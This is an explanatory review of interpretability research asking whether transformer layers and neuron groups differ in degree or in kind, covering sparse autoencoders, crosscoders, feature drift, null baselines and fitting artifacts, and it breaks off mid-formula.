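# Do the layers and neuron groups of a transformer differ in degree or in kind?

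## What a difference in degree and a difference in kind would look like

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. The layers of a model share one design, but each normally has its own weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the layer computes. Training adjusts the weights of all layers together, and the layers end up behaving differently.

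If layers differ only in degree, they all have the same features and perform the same operations, but more strongly or more often in some places than in others. A difference in kind would mean that one layer has features or operations that another lacks entirely. Neurons, similarly, might vary continuously or fall into separate types with a gap between them. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a related disagreement among researchers. On the "iterative inference" hypothesis, every layer slightly improves the prediction, and many layers do overlapping work. On the "circuit" hypothesis, particular components have specialised jobs. Lad and colleagues consider it unclear how the two fit together.

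### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a description of the transformer that later papers still use. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP works on each position separately. Between the layers runs the residual stream, one vector per token position. A layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In the notation of *MoRFI* (2026), slightly simplified, a vector h enters the layer and a vector h′ leaves it:

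b = h + Attention(LayerNorm(h))

h′ = b + MLP(LayerNorm(b))

LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size. Some models, such as the Pythia family, run the two parts of a layer in parallel rather than in sequence. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

The MLP's first matrix turns the stream's vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. An activation function then acts on each number separately. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative numbers into zero. A second matrix turns the result into the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. Each number in the longer list is an MLP neuron. Its input weights determine which direction in the stream makes it fire, and its output weights determine which direction it adds when it does.

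*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way. The residual stream has no such coordinates, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weights to match, and have the same model.

### Features, superposition and dictionaries

Neurons that respond to one coherent thing seem to be rare in language models. Researchers call these neurons monosemantic, and call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to a mixture of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

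Much of the field has therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. "This text is in Korean" and "the current word is a surname" could both be features. A stricter definition is hard to give. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions and advised against settling on one early.

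One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, so when one feature is active, several others appear faintly active too. The network can tolerate this noise if most features are inactive most of the time, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

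A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i (a vector of length one), and f_i(x) is how active the feature is on input x, which is zero for nearly all features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, and the penalty keeps the sum short. The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary has. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features to the same 512 neurons, so any count of the features "in" a layer depends on the dictionary used.

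### Strength by layer

Bricken and colleagues worked with a model that had one layer. For a model with many, the formula needs a term for how strongly each feature shows up at each depth. Write a_l(x) for the activation at layer l:

a_l(x) ≈ b_l + Σ_i g_(l,i) f_i(x) u_(l,i)

The activation f_i(x) still depends only on the input. The strength g_(l,i) is nonnegative and measures how much feature i contributes at layer l when it is active, and the unit vector u_(l,i) gives the direction of that contribution. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which estimates g by fitting one dictionary to all layers at once.

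Layers differ in degree if, for most features, g is above zero at every layer and changes smoothly from one layer to the next. They differ in kind if, for many features, g is zero at some layers and clearly above zero at others, with few values in between.

Doubling f_i everywhere and halving g_(l,i) at every layer leaves the sum unchanged, so only the ratios between a feature's strengths at different layers are meaningful. Lindsey and colleagues scale each feature's strengths so that the largest is 1 when they plot them. They also put all layers on a common scale before fitting, because layers differ in the overall size of their activations. As a result, if the stream grows with depth while a feature's contribution stays constant, the feature's share of the total shrinks and g falls, even though no layer has changed the feature.

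### A feature can be present where no layer computes it

Layers only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it. Suppose layer 3 of a 30-layer model detects that a text is in French, and no later layer alters the result. The French feature will still be close to full strength in the stream at layer 20, though layer 20 had no part in producing it. High values of g along the stream are therefore partly a consequence of the architecture, and they make layers look more alike than their computations are.

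Counting features separately in each layer can inflate the total. In a hypothetical case from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present from some layer onward, and two later layers combine them into a third. Separate dictionaries for each of the five layers would list 13 features instead of three, because most of the 13 are copies that the stream has carried forward.

The remedy is to measure g both in the stream, which shows what is available to a layer, and in the vector that the layer itself adds, which shows what the layer contributes. A feature could have a flat profile on the first measure and a single spike on the second. Lindsey and colleagues point out that even a gradual rise has more than one explanation, since several layers might build the feature jointly, or one layer might produce it and the next amplify it.

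A feature written by an early layer may not still be available to a later one. In two language models, *Talking Heads* traced features that early layers write into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read out, so a feature can pass through many layers before reaching the one that uses it. But some layers may erase features. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would remove from the stream whatever activated them. They offered this as a hint of "memory management", not as an established function.

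### Features, operations and neuron groups can come apart

Layers can differ in their operations as well as their features. A layer's operation is the rule that determines what it adds to the stream, given what it reads. Two neighbouring layers may read almost the same features, while one copies a name from earlier in the sentence and the other combines two features already at the current position. These layers differ in degree in their features, but in kind in their operations. The reverse is also possible. Two layers might both recognise a subject and add a fact about it, but hold entirely different facts.

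Whether neurons form groups is a third question. The neurons of a layer might sort into types with hardly any intermediate cases, or they might vary continuously along a few axes, and either could happen in a model whose layers all share the same features. A result on one question does not settle the others, and much of the apparent conflict in the literature arises because experiments test different things. For example, exchanging two layers tests their operations, while a dictionary tests their features.

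### When are two features the same?

We can say that a feature is present at layers 5 and 6 only if we know it is the same feature at both. Researchers judge this by whether the two features have the same direction, respond to the same inputs, or have the same effect on the model's output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) expresses all three criteria as cosines, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

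- Direction: the cosine between the two dictionary vectors, d_j · d_k.
- Triggering inputs: E[f_j f_k] / √(E[f_j²] E[f_k²]), where E is the average over inputs. This is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they never occur together.
- Causal effect: the same kind of normalised average, taken over the changes in the model's output that result from removing each feature.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features' similarity in direction and their similarity in triggering inputs do not constrain each other. Either similarity can be 1 while the other is 0, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, one dictionary may split a feature for legal terms into two entries, one for contracts and one for news reports. Both entries can point in the same direction even though they never fire on the same input. Two features can also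 always fire together while their directions are at right angles.

If the rest of the model acted as a fixed linear map, the causal similarity of two features would equal the similarity of their triggering inputs multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the map has transformed them. Two features therefore could not be more alike in effect than in their triggers. Two directions at right angles can still have identical effects, because the later part of the model may send both to the same place. Real models are not linear, so the equation holds only approximately and for small changes. The proofs also concern dictionaries trained at the same place in a model. Comparisons across layers are further complicated because less of the model comes after the later layer's feature.

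Whether layers differ in degree or in kind can depend on the criterion used to identify a feature. For example, if a feature's direction turned by 20 degrees at every layer, its directions in neighbouring layers would have a cosine similarity of 0.94. The similarity would be 0.5 for layers three apart and would soon fall to about zero for layers further apart. This would count as a series of features, each present in a few layers, if features are identified by direction, but as one feature shared by all layers if they are identified by the inputs that trigger them. Lindsey and colleagues call such turning "feature drift" and allow for it. They contrast their approach with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, which also fitted one dictionary to all layers but required each feature to keep its direction. The formula for strength by layer also allows drift, since the direction u_(l,i) may change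 with the layer, although f_i(x) may not.

"Same direction" is ambiguous. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as a pair of directions, one that the encoder reads from the stream and one that the decoder writes into it. Two features could share one of these directions but not the other.

Some evidence suggests that features in different layers have similar meanings when their directions match very closely. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched features across layers by direction and compared machine-written explanations of what each one responds to. The similarity of the explanations averaged 0.682 for the strongest matches and 0.157 for the weakest. But the strong matches were overwhelmingly features for single tokens such as "Cruz" or "Scott", which are among the easiest to carry from one layer to the next, so the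 result may not extend to more abstract features.

Direction does much worse at finding causal links. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) examines how a feature in the stream of Pythia-160M, a small open model, combines with a feature in the MLP's output to produce a feature in the next layer's stream. The researchers removed the MLP's feature and checked whether the resulting feature changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate combinations, 38,125 passed. In 88.0% of those, neither source feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the result, so a search by direction would have missed them. In the larger Gemma-3-4B the figure was 53.6%, but the test covered only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates. Helping to cause a feature is a weaker relation than being the same feature, and many of these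 low cosines are probably correct because the MLP made something new. The study therefore doesn't show that direction fails to identify a feature that merely persists.

### Cut-offs can create or remove a difference in kind

Droste and colleagues also repeated the Pythia count on the same model with a cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.7. The share of missed links fell from 88.0% to 62.1%.

Suppose a feature's strength g is 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in layers 1 to 4. With a cut-off of 0.05, the feature is present in all four layers, and the layers differ in degree. With a cut-off of 0.2, it is absent from layer 4, and the same strengths count as a difference in kind. With a cut-off of 0.5, it is present only in layers 1 and 2. The percentage of features called "layer-specific" therefore means little without the distribution of strengths behind it.

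A gap in feature strengths shows up as a flat stretch in a plot of the number of features present against the cut-off. For example, if all strengths are either below 0.02 or above 0.4, every cut-off between these values gives the same count. If strengths vary continuously, the plot slopes all the way. The plot is easy to draw and more informative than a count at any one cut-off.

A score can also have a threshold built into it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that trained models fell into two groups by their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, which could by itself have produced the two groups. The paper therefore also checked a continuous measure, the probability that the models assigned to the right answers, and the two groups remained. Studies of neurons and layers need the same check whenever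 they start from a yes-or-no label.

The fitting procedure is a subtler source of false gaps. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares a base model with its chat version rather than one layer with another, but the mathematics is the same. A standard crosscoder appeared to sort features cleanly into base-only, chat-only and shared. However, its training penalizes each feature in proportion to its strength in each model. When a feature contributes only a little, the penalty can outweigh the gain in accuracy, and the fitted strength drops to exactly zero. A true strength of 0.1 then comes out as 0, which makes a difference in degree look like a difference in kind. In other cases, the feature was present in the base model, but the crosscoder represented it there with a combination of other dictionary entries.

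Minder and colleagues exposed both errors by computing, for each supposedly absent feature, the multiple of it that best explained the base model's activations. If the feature were absent, that multiple should be close to zero relative to the chat model's. For many features it was not, so zeros from the older type of crosscoder are weak evidence of absence. A different training rule, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and does not penalize their strength, largely removed the problem. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adopted that rule for the same reason.

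### Averages hide clusters

Suppose the neurons in two groups are scored for how strongly they respond to French. In one group, 10% of the neurons score 10 and the rest score 0. In the other, every neuron scores 1. Only the first group contains a distinct set of French neurons, but both groups have a mean of 1. Their standard deviations differ (3 and 0), but a smooth, very lopsided distribution can have the same mean and standard deviation as the first group without containing a distinct set. Only the full distribution can show a gap between French neurons and the rest. Many published curves plot an average per layer against depth. A smooth curve of this kind could equally come from neurons of one type that gradually change or from two fixed types in gradually changing proportions.

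Finding clusters with an algorithm does not show that a gap separates them, since most clustering algorithms return clusters whatever the data look like. For each neuron, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) divides the languages into exactly two sets according to how the neuron responds to them. The paper describes the number two as a decision about selection, not an assumption that two groups exist. The method is useful for finding candidate neurons, but it cannot show that there is a gap.

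Neuroscientists have argued for longer over a similar question, whether cells come in types. In *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) used 32 numbers to describe the shape of each of 32,571 neurons from the visual cortex of a mouse. They then generated artificial data from 20 clusters and gradually widened the clusters, so that they knew how separate the clusters were at each stage. When the artificial clusters were far apart, repeated runs of the clustering algorithm agreed closely (at least 0.85 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). On the real neurons, agreement between runs was 0.63, about the same as for artificial clusters that overlapped heavily.

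Weis and colleagues also applied the dip statistic, which measures how far a distribution departs from the nearest one with a single peak, to neighbouring clusters. A few groups were distinct, including certain cells in the fifth layer of the cortex, while other clusters seemed to be more or less arbitrary divisions of a continuum. They concluded that neuron shapes mostly form a continuum with some exceptions, and that discreteness is itself a matter of degree. The layers and neuron groups of a transformer could also form a continuum with some exceptions.

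### What chance alone would give

The artificial data of Weis and colleagues served as a null baseline, a version of the measurement in which the researcher knows that the effect is absent or how large it is. The choice of baseline matters for ePAIRS, a test used in two other studies of brain cells, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* and *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*. ePAIRS measures the angle between each neuron's response profile and those of its nearest neighbours. Small angles suggest clusters, but correlations between responses also produce small angles, because they stretch the cloud of points that the profiles form. Compared with a round cloud, which lacks those correlations, unclustered data could look clustered. The test therefore compares the data with random points from a single stretched cloud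 that has the same correlations and no clusters.

Matching features across layers needs a different baseline, which is the number of features left unmatched between two dictionaries trained on the same layer. Researchers usually pair each feature in one layer's dictionary with its closest counterpart in another's, as Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and only 30% of the features had a close counterpart. The similarities formed two peaks, matched features and "orphans", which is the pattern a difference in kind would produce. Finding no partner for half the features in two layers would therefore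 not by itself show that the layers differ in kind. Only unmatched features in excess of the baseline count as evidence about the layers.

The table applies this reasoning to the main types of measurement. "Degree" and "kind" refer in each row to the matter named in brackets.

| Measurement | Prediction if the difference is of degree | Prediction if the difference is of kind | Null baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
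| Distribution of strengths g (features) | One continuous spread with few zeros; the number of features "present" changes steadily with the cut-off | A pile at zero, a pile well above it and little between; the number stays flat over a range of cut-offs | The same fit to artificial data with known strengths, and to activations shuffled so that layers no longer see the same input |
| Cluster test (neuron groups) | Neighbours no closer than chance; a dip statistic near zero; clusters that change from run to run | Two or more peaks; the same clusters in every run | Random points with the data's own correlations; artificial clusters of known separation |
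| Cross-layer matching (features) | Most features have a counterpart in most layers; similarity falls gradually with distance | Many features have no counterpart beyond certain layers, with a break in similarity | Two dictionaries trained on the same layer from different random starts |
| Layer swap (operations) | Little damage between neighbours, growing smoothly with distance | Severe damage for particular layers, even between neighbours | Deletion of the same layer, which Lad and colleagues used; a layer with random weights in its place |
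| Ablation of a neuron group, meaning the removal of its output (neuron groups) | Damage in proportion to the group's size and activity, spread over many abilities | Loss of one ability while others survive | Random neurons from the same layer, equal in number and typical activity |
| Weight sharing, meaning one set of weights for several layers (operations) | Little loss, especially if each layer keeps a few scaling factors of its own | A clear loss that scaling factors do not repair | A model without sharing that has the same number of weights, and one that has the same number of layers |

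## One dictionary of features fitted to all layers

A direct way to test whether layers share their features is to fit a single dictionary to all of them and see how strongly each entry contributes at each layer. This is what a crosscoder does. For each token, its encoder takes the activation vectors of all the layers and computes one set of feature activations:

f(x) = ReLU(Σ_l E_l a_l(x) + c)

E_l is a matrix of encoder weights for layer l, and c is a constant vector. The decoder then approximates every layer from the same activations, using a different matrix for each:

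â_l(x) = D_l f(x) + b_l

Column i of D_l is the vector that feature i contributes at layer l. Its length, the decoder norm, is the strength g_(l,i) defined earlier, and its direction is u_(l,i). Training minimises the following sum, averaged over many tokens:

Σ_l ‖a_l(x) − â_l(x)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) Σ_l g_(l,i)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

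### Why the penalty favours features confined to few layers

The penalty adds up a feature's strengths over the layers. Lindsey and colleagues also considered taking the square root of the sum of the squared strengths, which amounts to treating a feature's vectors at all layers as one long vector. They found this gave a better trade-off between error and the number of active features. They kept the plain sum because it brings out layer-specific features and makes the loss comparable with that of separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

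Suppose, for example, that a feature has activation 1 whenever it is active, overlaps with no other feature, and has true strengths of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in four layers. With λ = 0.2, training picks the g that minimises (s − g)² + 0.2g at each layer, where s is the true strength. The solution is s − 0.1, or zero if that is negative, so the fitted strengths are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the feature disappears from the fourth layer. The square-root penalty would multiply all four strengths by about 0.92, and none would reach zero.

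The plain sum also does not favour using one dictionary entry for a feature that several layers share. A feature with strength 1 at 18 layers adds 18 units to the penalty, and so do eighteen separate features that fire on the same inputs, each with strength 1 at one layer. Under the square-root penalty, the shared feature would add only 4.2. With the plain sum, the only pressure to merge the copies comes from the limited number of entries in the dictionary.

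The penalty in this type of crosscoder works against features with long, gradual tails across many layers, so finding such a tail is stronger evidence than finding a strength that drops abruptly to zero. The penalty alone can produce an abrupt drop.

### One crosscoder against 18 separate dictionaries

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the first results of this kind in October 2024 as a preliminary note, asking readers to treat them like results shown at a lab meeting. They fitted one crosscoder to the residual stream of an 18-layer language model and, for comparison, trained a separate SAE on each layer. They gave the penalty the same weight in both cases and varied the number of features and the length of training.

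For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. That would be hard to explain if every layer had its own features, because each entry in the shared dictionary would then serve only one layer. The result is therefore evidence against the most extreme version of a difference in kind. It does not show that features are shared across the whole model, because the crosscoder would also have an advantage if only neighbouring layers shared features, or if the residual stream merely carried features forward.

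The advantage disappears if one counts computation instead of features. A crosscoder with F features takes about as much computation to train as 18 SAEs with F features each, or 18F in total. With large amounts of computation, the crosscoder needed roughly twice as much as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss. But Lindsey and colleagues found that the crosscoder needed far fewer active features to describe all 18 layers together for a given error, because separate SAEs have a separate copy of a persisting feature at every layer.

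### Most features peak at one layer and fade

Lindsey and colleagues then plotted strength against depth for 50 randomly sampled features, which they considered representative of the whole dictionary. Most features peak at a particular layer and weaken on both sides of it. The decline is sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many features remain fairly strong across most or all of the model.

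These curves come closest to showing the strengths g directly, and most of them look like differences in degree. Some features are also local, as a difference in kind would require. The note doesn't report how many features fall to zero or whether intermediate strengths are rare, so we can't tell from it how large the local group is or whether a gap separates it from the rest.

Part of the fading comes from putting all layers on a common scale, which makes a feature that the layers leave unchanged appear to weaken as the stream around it grows. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) found that the average length of the stream's vectors grows with depth in six Pythia models. But this growth cannot explain a rise before the peak, because it lowers relative strengths.

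During the rise, a small strength well before the peak doesn't prove that the feature is already there. The encoder takes all layers as input at once, so a feature's activation can depend on something that the model computes only at layer 10. The decoder can still give this feature some strength at layer 3 if the stream there differs on the tokens where the feature is active. Layer 3 might hold only the inputs that layer 10 uses to compute the feature.

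*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two example features from Pythia-160m. A feature for terms from visual media is strongest in the early layers and declines steadily, while a feature for expressions of time grows with depth and peaks late. These examples illustrate a broader pattern, in which features for the meaning of single words peak early and features for longer stretches of text peak later. They don't show how common either profile is.

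### Features change direction as they persist

A crosscoder allows a feature's direction to change across layers, so Lindsey and colleagues examined how far the directions of 36 randomly selected features move. Most directions are much more stable than chance would produce, but they still drift substantially, even across layers where the feature stays strong. Some features keep nearly the same direction for as long as they are present. Others change direction about as fast as they fade, and at least one persists through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly.

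If later layers left a feature unchanged, its direction in the stream would not move, so the drift is evidence that layers do more than pass features along. It is evidence for a single feature across many layers only if responding to the same inputs is enough to make two features the same. Suppose an early layer marks the word "Paris" and a later layer adds the fact that Paris is in France whenever that word appears. Both respond to the same tokens, so a crosscoder could combine them in a single entry with a changing direction. That entry would show a difference in degree, even though the later layer added something new.

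A crosscoder's design also makes it harder for layers to share features, because each feature has only one activation per token for the whole model. If a feature fires on all uses of "bank" at layer 4 but only on the financial ones at layer 12, no single dictionary entry can represent it accurately at both layers.

### No natural span

If features typically lasted for a certain number of layers, it would be useful to know that number. Lindsey and colleagues tried crosscoders in which each feature could read from and write to only a window of K neighbouring layers. K = 1 is equivalent to separate SAEs, and K = 18 is the ordinary crosscoder. They hoped to find a window that kept most of the benefit with less compute, but the loss changed almost linearly with K, and no value of K stood out.

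This is evidence against features being confined to separate blocks of layers. If no feature extended beyond a block of six layers, for instance, widening the window past six would bring little further improvement. We would expect a straight line if features had a wide range of spans, some local and some running through most of the model. But the same line could also result if every feature faded gradually, because the loss is an average over all features.

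Another experiment did group layers, across three models of different sizes. Lindsey and colleagues fitted one crosscoder to ten evenly spaced layers from each model, so every feature had 30 strengths, one for each layer. They decomposed these strengths into four components, each a pattern of layers and models that tend to share features. One component covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their late layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models.

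The researchers suggest that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. But they set the number of components to four, and the method returns four whether or not the layers fall into four groups. The experiment shows which layers have the most in common but doesn't establish that there is a break between them.

### Three groups of features around one MLP

Lindsey and colleagues found the sharpest division when they compared the residual stream just before a single layer's MLP with the output that the MLP adds to it. In this crosscoder, the encoder takes only the stream before the MLP as input, and the decoder reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. For each feature, they computed the share of its strength in the MLP's output.

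The shares formed three clear groups. Some features contribute only to the stream before the MLP, some contribute to both vectors, and some contribute only to the output. Lindsey and colleagues call the features found only in the output "newly computed". Many of these features represent something more abstract than the features that feed them. One responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are features for individual words of this sort.

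This apparent difference in kind is compatible with the mostly gradual curves across depth, because the curves show what has accumulated in the stream, while the three groups show what one MLP does to it. Suppose the MLP of layer 5 writes a feature with strength 0.3, and the MLPs of layers 6, 7 and 8 each add 0.2 in the same direction. If nothing later touches the feature and the stream keeps its length, the strengths after these layers are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, followed by a plateau. The feature belongs to the newly computed group at layer 5 and to the shared group from layers 6 to 8, and at layer 12 it appears only before the MLP. A feature can pass through all three groups while its strength in the stream rises smoothly. Neighbouring MLPs could also differ in kind in the features they write while the stream on either side of them differs only in degree.

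The MLP experiment also helps to explain drift. Among features with 30% to 70% of their strength in the MLP's output, the directions before the MLP and in its output were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied widely. Many features therefore seem to leave the MLP in a different direction from the one they had when they entered. If a feature has length 1 in the stream and the MLP adds a copy of length 0.36 at right angles to it, the sum points about 20 degrees away from the original. Additions of this size over several layers would turn the feature substantially.

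### One direction per feature at every layer

The fixed-direction dictionary of Yun and colleagues, from 2021, was probably the first attempt to track learned features across layers. Lawson and colleagues returned to fixed directions with the multi-layer SAE. This is an ordinary SAE that sees vectors from all layers of the stream as separate training examples:

a_l(x) ≈ b + Σ_i h_i(a_l(x)) d_i

The direction d_i has no layer index, so it is the same at every layer. The activation h_i depends on the vector at layer l, so a feature can be active at one layer and inactive at the next on the same token. A crosscoder identifies a feature across layers in the opposite way, by fixing its activation and letting its direction change. Lawson and colleagues first tried a design that joined all layers into one long vector, as a crosscoder does. They dropped it because, with a single set of activations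 for all layers, they could not follow a feature's activity from layer to layer.

Their main dictionaries allowed 32 active features per vector and had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. To measure how widely a feature is spread, they treated its activations at different layers as a distribution over layer numbers and computed the variance. A feature active at only one layer has a variance of zero.

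How widely a feature's activity spread across layers depended heavily on whether it was measured on one token or many. Pooled over 10 million tokens, a typical feature's activity was widely spread, with a variance 54% to 88% of that for all features together. On a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the same feature's pooled variance. For comparison, activity spread evenly over 24 layers has a variance of about 48. If a feature's pooled variance is 70% of that, its standard deviation is 5.8 layers. If its variance on one token is 5% of the pooled figure, the standard deviation on that token is 1.3 layers.

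Lawson and colleagues found that most features active on a given prompt were active at a single layer, but that layer differed from one token to another. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. The result fits neither view well. Most features appear at many layers across a large text, so the layers do not have separate sets of features. But the simplest picture of a difference in degree would have the same features present throughout the model on any given token, and they aren't. A chart that pools many tokens can make a feature look active at many layers at once, even if it is active at only one layer on each token.

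The design probably exaggerates how brief these events are. It keeps only the 32 most active features at each layer and sets the rest to zero. A feature that slips from 30th to 35th place between two layers will seem to vanish, though it may have weakened only slightly. A feature will also seem to vanish if its direction drifts so far that it stops activating its old dictionary entry, and it may then activate another one instead.

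Lawson and colleagues tested for the effect of changing directions in two ways. They first looked for duplicate features, which should appear as pairs pointing in similar directions. They found slightly more such pairs than among random vectors, but far fewer than in artificial dictionaries that contained noisy copies for every layer. Near-identical copies are therefore unlikely, although this test would miss copies whose directions had changed a lot.

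They also trained versions in which a "tuned lens", a learned linear map for each layer, first translated the activations into coordinates closer to those of the final layer. If mismatched coordinates fully explained the single-layer activity, this translation should have spread features over more layers. The spread on single tokens did increase relative to the pooled spread, but the pooled spread itself fell to between 37% and 41% of the total for the dictionary sizes they tried on the smaller Pythia models. Changing directions thus seem to account for some of the single-layer activity, but correcting for them this way did not make the features persist across all layers. The lens is an imperfect correction because it is trained to match the model's final predictions, not to align individual features.

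By the pooled measure, features were spread more widely across layers in larger models, and this held broadly across the Pythia family. Neighbouring layers of the larger models also had more similar activation vectors, which would make it easier for the same feature to be active at both. But the entropy of the distribution over layers rose only slightly with size, and the proportion of layers at which a feature fired on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens did not rise. The claim that features extend over more of a larger model therefore rests mainly on variance, which is higher for a feature active at layers 0 and 5 than for one active at layers 2, 3 and 4.

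Lawson and colleagues also tested how well a dictionary fitted to one layer describes another. They excluded the final layer. The table gives the fraction of variance left unexplained in Pythia-70m, with layers numbered from 0.

| Dictionary trained on | Tested on layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.067 | 0.380 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.676 |
| Layer 1 | 0.296 | 0.101 | 0.473 | 0.576 | 0.645 |
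| Layer 2 | 0.653 | 0.427 | 0.102 | 0.439 | 0.609 |
| Layer 3 | 0.709 | 0.582 | 0.338 | 0.091 | 0.474 |
| Layer 4 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.570 | 0.404 | 0.136 |
| All layers | 0.069 | 0.112 | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

Each dictionary misses 7 to 14% of the variance on its own layer and 30 to 47% one layer away, and the error keeps growing with distance. If all layers used the same features in the same directions, the numbers in each column would be nearly equal. The steady growth fits gradual drift better than a boundary between two groups of layers. In the larger Pythia-410m, however, the error changes sharply between the dictionaries trained on layers 4 and 5, which would be a natural place to look for a boundary.

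The last row is less informative than it seems. A single dictionary of the same size covers all five layers almost as well as five dictionaries do. But it has 32,768 entries for vectors of 512 numbers, so it could have room for a partly separate set of features at each layer.

### When the penalty makes shared features look exclusive

The main objection to the early crosscoder results comes from Minder and colleagues, who compared base and chat models and found that the penalty made shared features look exclusive to one model. They call it "complete shrinkage" when the penalty cuts a weak feature's strength to zero, as it did to the strength of 0.1 in the example above, and "latent decoupling" when other entries represent the feature in one of the models. Decoupling can occur because the penalty is no larger for separate entries than for one shared entry.

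Minder and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after training for chat. A standard crosscoder on layer 13 of both versions found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model. To tell the two errors apart, they measured the ratio of each feature's presence in the base model to its presence in the chat model. They did this separately for the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. A high ratio in the reconstructed part indicates decoupling, while a high ratio in the missed part indicates shrinkage, because the feature was there but had no entry to represent it.

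To pass the test, a feature needed a ratio of at most 0.2 in the missed part and 0.5 in the reconstructed part, and most of the 3,176 features failed. The researchers also found pairs of "chat-only" and "base-only" features that pointed in exactly the same direction, as would be expected if the crosscoder had split one shared feature in two. They concluded that the clean division into three groups came largely from the loss function.

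The remedy is a training rule called BatchTopK, which does not penalize a feature's strength. It also allows only a fixed number of active features per batch, which discourages using two entries for one shared feature. With this rule, most features that appeared exclusive to the chat model passed the test, and hardly any showed signs of either error.

Minder and colleagues checked the result by adding features to the base model's activations and running them through the remaining layers of the chat model. They split 3,176 features in half by how exclusive to the chat model each feature seemed from its strengths. With BatchTopK, adding the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens examined, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the half that seemed more exclusive did no better than the other. The strengths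 were therefore informative about the models when the crosscoder was trained with BatchTopK, but almost uninformative with the standard training rule.

Minder and colleagues compared two models at the same depth and did not compare layers, but their argument also applies to layers because the penalty works the same way on both. A feature that persists from layer 3 to layer 15 could appear as one entry for layers 3 to 9 and another for layers 10 to 15, each with an abrupt edge where they meet. The three groups around the MLP are in doubt for the same reason, since Lindsey and colleagues used the plain-sum penalty in all their experiments. The groups may be real, but we can't tell from the published evidence how far apart they would be without the penalty. Checking the "newly computed" features for traces in the stream before the MLP would help settle this.

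Some exclusive features remained under BatchTopK, so the objection does not rule out all differences in kind. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the new rule, they cannot distinguish a truly new feature from an old one that has begun to fire on different inputs. This limitation could matter a great deal across layers, because Lawson and colleagues found that the activity of the same direction varied considerably with depth.

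### Strengths spread over layers while activations depend on a few

A crosscoder without the penalty should be less likely to hide weak features. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained such crosscoders with BatchTopK on eight middle layers of four models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They summarised how evenly a feature is spread with the ratio

coherence = Σ_l s_l / max_l s_l

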